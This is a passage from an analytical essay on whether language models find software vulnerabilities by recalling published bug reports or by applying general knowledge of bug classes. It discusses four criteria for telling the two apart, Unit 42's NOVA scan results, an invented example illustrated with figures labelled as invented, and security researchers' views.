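The overflow in CGIF may be a rare kind of bug, since it occurs because compressed data can be larger than the original. If a model had seen a record of only one such mistake, in another library, removing that record might greatly reduce its chance of finding the CGIF flaw. Yet a model that found the flaw with the help of that record would have applied a lesson from one bug to different code, as a good reviewer does after reading a bug report.

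Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of learning to human semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They want models to have semantic memory without episodic memory. If only one example of a kind of mistake has been published, a model may not be able to learn the general lesson without depending on that example.

### Four proposed criteria

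The simplest way to exclude recall is to count only unreported flaws, as Anthropic did when it switched to zero-days. This does not always work, because the FreeBSD flaw was unreported but nearly identical to a published one. Anthropic could fairly reply that the model did not recall a record of this particular flaw, since no one had written an advisory for it. But the criterion also excludes good evidence. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine unrecalled bugs, and these would not count because they had already been reported, although memory probably explains few of them.

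A stricter criterion is that success must not depend on one remembered record. A model that remembers two write-ups of the same bug could meet this criterion and still be answering from memory, because it could lose either one and still have the other. Treating all the records of one bug as a single record solves this, but requires deciding what counts as one bug. The Kerberos advisory is effectively a record of the FreeBSD flaw if FreeBSD's function is a copy of MIT's, but a record of a variant if the two are separate bugs.

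The CGIF example is harder for this criterion to handle, because a model may depend on a single write-up and still have learned something general from it. The best reply is to measure how removing the write-up affects the detection of other bugs. If the detection rate falls for only one bug, the model was probably using the write-up as an answer. If the rate also falls for similar bugs in twenty unrelated programs, the model had learned a bug class from it.

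Another possible criterion is whether the knowledge the model used was general. This fits the ordinary idea of expertise, but experts also know very specific facts. Knowing that SQLite uses -1 for the row ID, for example, is useless outside SQLite, but nobody would accuse a database specialist of cheating for knowing it. A defender of the criterion could reply that this fact is general enough, since it helps with every virtual table in SQLite, whereas remembering one missing check helps only once.

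That definition of generality is sensible but hard to apply, because an observer would have to know which piece of knowledge produced the answer. The eight models' reports on the FreeBSD function do not show this.

Testing whether a model's skill transfers to unrelated code is much easier, but failing that test does not show that the model was recalling known bugs. A specialist who has worked on Linux file servers for ten years could do badly at reviewing a web browser without having memorized the file-server bugs.

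Transfer tests help predict how a model will do on its next task, but they don't establish how it made an earlier discovery. A model could pass every transfer test and still have remembered the Kerberos flaw when it read FreeBSD's code. A company that wants to use a model on its private code still has good reason to run these tests, because it may not care why a model fails.

Of the four, dependence on the records of a single flaw is closest to what people usually mean by recall, though outsiders can seldom measure it. Transfer is the most useful for predicting a model's performance. Whether a flaw was unreported matters most to the software's maintainers.

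### Checking 14,090 findings against the public record

Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched for unreported flaws with NOVA, a system that combines several language models with conventional tools. According to Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, NOVA scanned 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. It accepted a model's finding only after building a demonstration and rerunning that demonstration in a clean environment.

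Unit 42 then compared the findings with public sources, and only 85 (0.6%) matched a known vulnerability. Most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. If "most" means more than half, no more than 42 of the findings could have been public when NOVA found them. This is strong evidence that NOVA was not simply repeating published bug reports.

A low rate of matches with published flaws is much weaker evidence that the models did not use memories of older flaws. Developers usually repair a flaw once it is public, so current code contains relatively few published flaws for a model to recall. A system that relied heavily on memories of similar bugs could also have a very low match rate. The FreeBSD flaw would not have matched a published flaw when Mythos Preview found it.

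A match does not prove recall either, because two people can find the same bug independently. wtarreau (2026) writes in *Significant raise of reports* that the Linux kernel's security list now receives duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. The list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by March 2026, most of them correct. Unit 42 also concludes from its 85 matches that many organisations are now scanning the same software.

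NOVA reviews each project's history, so some of its findings may have started from an old fix, as in the Ghostscript case. Unit 42 does not say how many did. Comparing the findings with published flaws would not detect this, because the new flaw would be a different bug from the one that was fixed.

The total also overstates how many separate ideas the models needed. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of these flaws. Unit 42 does not say whether the total of 14,090 includes all 4,141 cases. If it does, there may be only about 10,000 separate flaws under the CVE Program's counting rules.

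The findings were also unevenly distributed. Seventeen PHP projects accounted for 2,740 of them, an average of 161 each. Access-control flaws were common in PHP, and many may be variants of one another.

A better check for resemblance would be to take a random sample of the findings and search for the closest older flaw to each. If 40 out of 200 had a close match, for example, that would suggest a share of about 20%, give or take 6 percentage points. Outsiders cannot do this yet. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* points out that Unit 42 has not named any of the affected projects or published any CVE numbers. Withholding details is reasonable while the flaws remain unpatched, but it means readers have to rely on Unit 42's own comparison.

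### One flaw at five distances

The four criteria are easier to compare on a single invented flaw. Suppose a photo-sharing site, written in PHP, gives each photo a number. The page that displays a photo checks that it belongs to the user, but the function that downloads it does not, so anyone can download a stranger's photo by changing the number in the web address. The developers fix the flaw and publish an advisory, which a model later reads in training. The model then sees five pieces of code:

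1. The exact published bug, in the site's old code.
2. A renamed copy, in which another site has taken the code, changed every name and removed the comments.
3. The same mistake in another language, after a programmer has translated the site into Go and left the check out again.
4. The same rule broken elsewhere, in an independently written payroll program that lets employees open each other's payslips by changing a number.
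5. A flaw in only the same CWE class, improper authorisation, in a forum where ordinary members can open a page meant for administrators.

If the criterion is that the flaw was unreported, the line probably falls between the exact bug and the renamed copy, because the developers of the second site do not know that their copy is vulnerable. But the CVE Program might give the renamed copy the existing CVE number, since the two products share the code. If the criterion is a separate CVE number, the line then falls after the renamed copy.

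If class knowledge has to be general, the line comes after the translation. In the cases up to and including the translation, a model only needs to remember that the download function doesn't check the owner. In the payroll program, it has to apply the broader rule that people should be able to open only their own records.

Using transfer to unrelated code as the criterion puts the line in the same place, because the payroll program is the first whose code does not descend from the photo site's. But the two criteria do not always give the same result. For example, programmers on separate teams could make the same mistake in handling the title field of an image format. A model that remembered this one mistake would find the bug in unrelated code, even though its knowledge was very specific.

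For the criterion that success must not depend on a remembered record, the line depends on the model. Suppose all five pieces of code are equally hard for models that never saw the record. These figures are invented too:

| Code | Found with the record | Found without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bug | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Renamed copy | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Another language | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
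| Same rule elsewhere | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Same CWE class only | 41% | 40% | 1 point |

With Feldman's example threshold of 0.5, only success on the exact bug counts as memorized, while a threshold of 0.25 also counts success on the renamed and translated versions. If a stronger model could find all five flaws 90% of the time without the record, the record could raise its success rate by at most 10 points, so even its success on the exact published bug would be good evidence of skill.

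The real cases do not fit the scale exactly. The bluemonday bug is close to the exact published bug, and FreeBSD's function is close to a renamed copy, although it kept many of the original names. The ksmbd logoff flaw and the Ghostscript flaw each break the same rule as an earlier bug, but in a different place. However, the Ghostscript flaw also needed the same check as the earlier one.

The SQLite bug does not fit on the scale because the seed concerned nearby code but a different mistake. Two flaws can be close together in the code without involving similar mistakes, or the reverse, so a useful description of a case has to cover both the location and the mistake.

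A practical test of how much an old flaw could have helped find a new one is whether the old flaw's fix, with the names changed, would also repair the new flaw. It would in bluemonday and FreeBSD, and probably in Ghostscript, but not in SQLite. For ksmbd, the answer depends on which fix is used. Heelan's first repair of the Kerberos flaw would not have fixed the new flaw, but the 2023 change that made logoff wait for every connection probably would have.

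On this evidence, the most defensible way to separate recall from class knowledge is to check whether the old fix would prevent the new flaw. If it would not, the model had to work out something that the old record did not contain. If it would, recall could explain most of the result, though the model may still have found the flaw by ordinary analysis. Anyone with both patches can apply this test without knowing what was in the training data.

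### Pattern knowledge in models and people

Some security researchers do not think the line matters. Heelan, for example, told a commenter that he cared about whether he could check a model's output, not how the model produced it. This is hard to dispute for anyone who wants to repair software, but checking a report shows only whether it is correct, not which flaws the model missed.

flyingpenguin treats the FreeBSD flaw's resemblance to the Kerberos one as proof of retrieval. The resemblance makes retrieval a possible explanation, which weakens the claim that the model must have reasoned its way to the flaw, but it doesn't prove that retrieval happened.

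Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities professionally for 15 years, sees pattern knowledge as a normal part of the job. In a February 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he called vulnerability research perhaps the software engineering problem best suited to language models, partly because so many of its patterns are public. He developed the idea in March in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026), writing that a model's weights contain "the complete library of documented 'bug classes'". He describes finding a vulnerability as matching code to a bug class and then working out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the mistake.

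Human experts collect narrow knowledge too. Ptacek recalls leading exploit developers who knew how particular font libraries laid out memory, only because that helped them attack browsers. He adds that his own most important findings tended to be boring. If people get credit for such work, it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's find just because it belongs to a familiar class.

That argument supports class knowledge better than instance recall, and one of Ptacek's examples shows how easily the two are confused. About a dozen years earlier, someone had combined three obscure details of the web framework Ruby on Rails to run code on other people's servers. Ptacek thinks that a model trained on the framework's code has already learned these details and only needs to be asked whether an anonymous user could run code. But the Rails flaw is public and caused weeks of disruption, so a model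 could also answer correctly about an old Rails application by recalling descriptions of the attack from its training data.

Merritt Baer, chief security officer at Enkrypt AI, described a shift in the newest models "from pattern-matching to hypothesis generation" in an interview with VentureBeat, which discussed the Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF finds. The CGIF flaw fits this description fairly well, but the contrast is too sharp. The hypothesis in Ghostscript was itself a pattern, that a check missing in one place might be missing in another, and people also get many of their hypotheses from old bugs.

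A model's success on well-documented bug classes does not show that it depends on the documentation. Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, says that models understand these classes better, but that the classes are also simpler and require less context. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori had AI agents build 28 applications and then scanned them. Injection flaws, which are common in security tutorials, were rare. The most common problems involved exhausting a server's resources. Avoiding them requires knowing how much traffic the server should handle, which is often not in the code.

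Theori's figures for one kind of access-control flaw, in which users can reach other people's data, suggest that context matters a good deal. Such flaws made up 11% of the findings in small applications and 28% in a large content-management system. The same public information about the class was available in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The figures concern how well models write code, not how well they find flaws, and a share can also rise because other problems become less common. Still, an easy rule evidently becomes harder to apply when it
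must hold across hundreds of functions instead of one.

A more serious challenge to Ptacek came from a researcher he consulted but does not name, who agreed that agents would find working zero-days in almost everything but regarded them as variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been published, and the researcher thought it remained to be seen whether models could work them out. Unlike flyingpenguin, the researcher accepted that models can apply bug classes to new code, but questioned whether they can discover a new class. A test on published flaws cannot settle this. A company with a private collection of unpublished techniques could test whether a model can work them out, as long as it kept them out of the prompt and the project's files.
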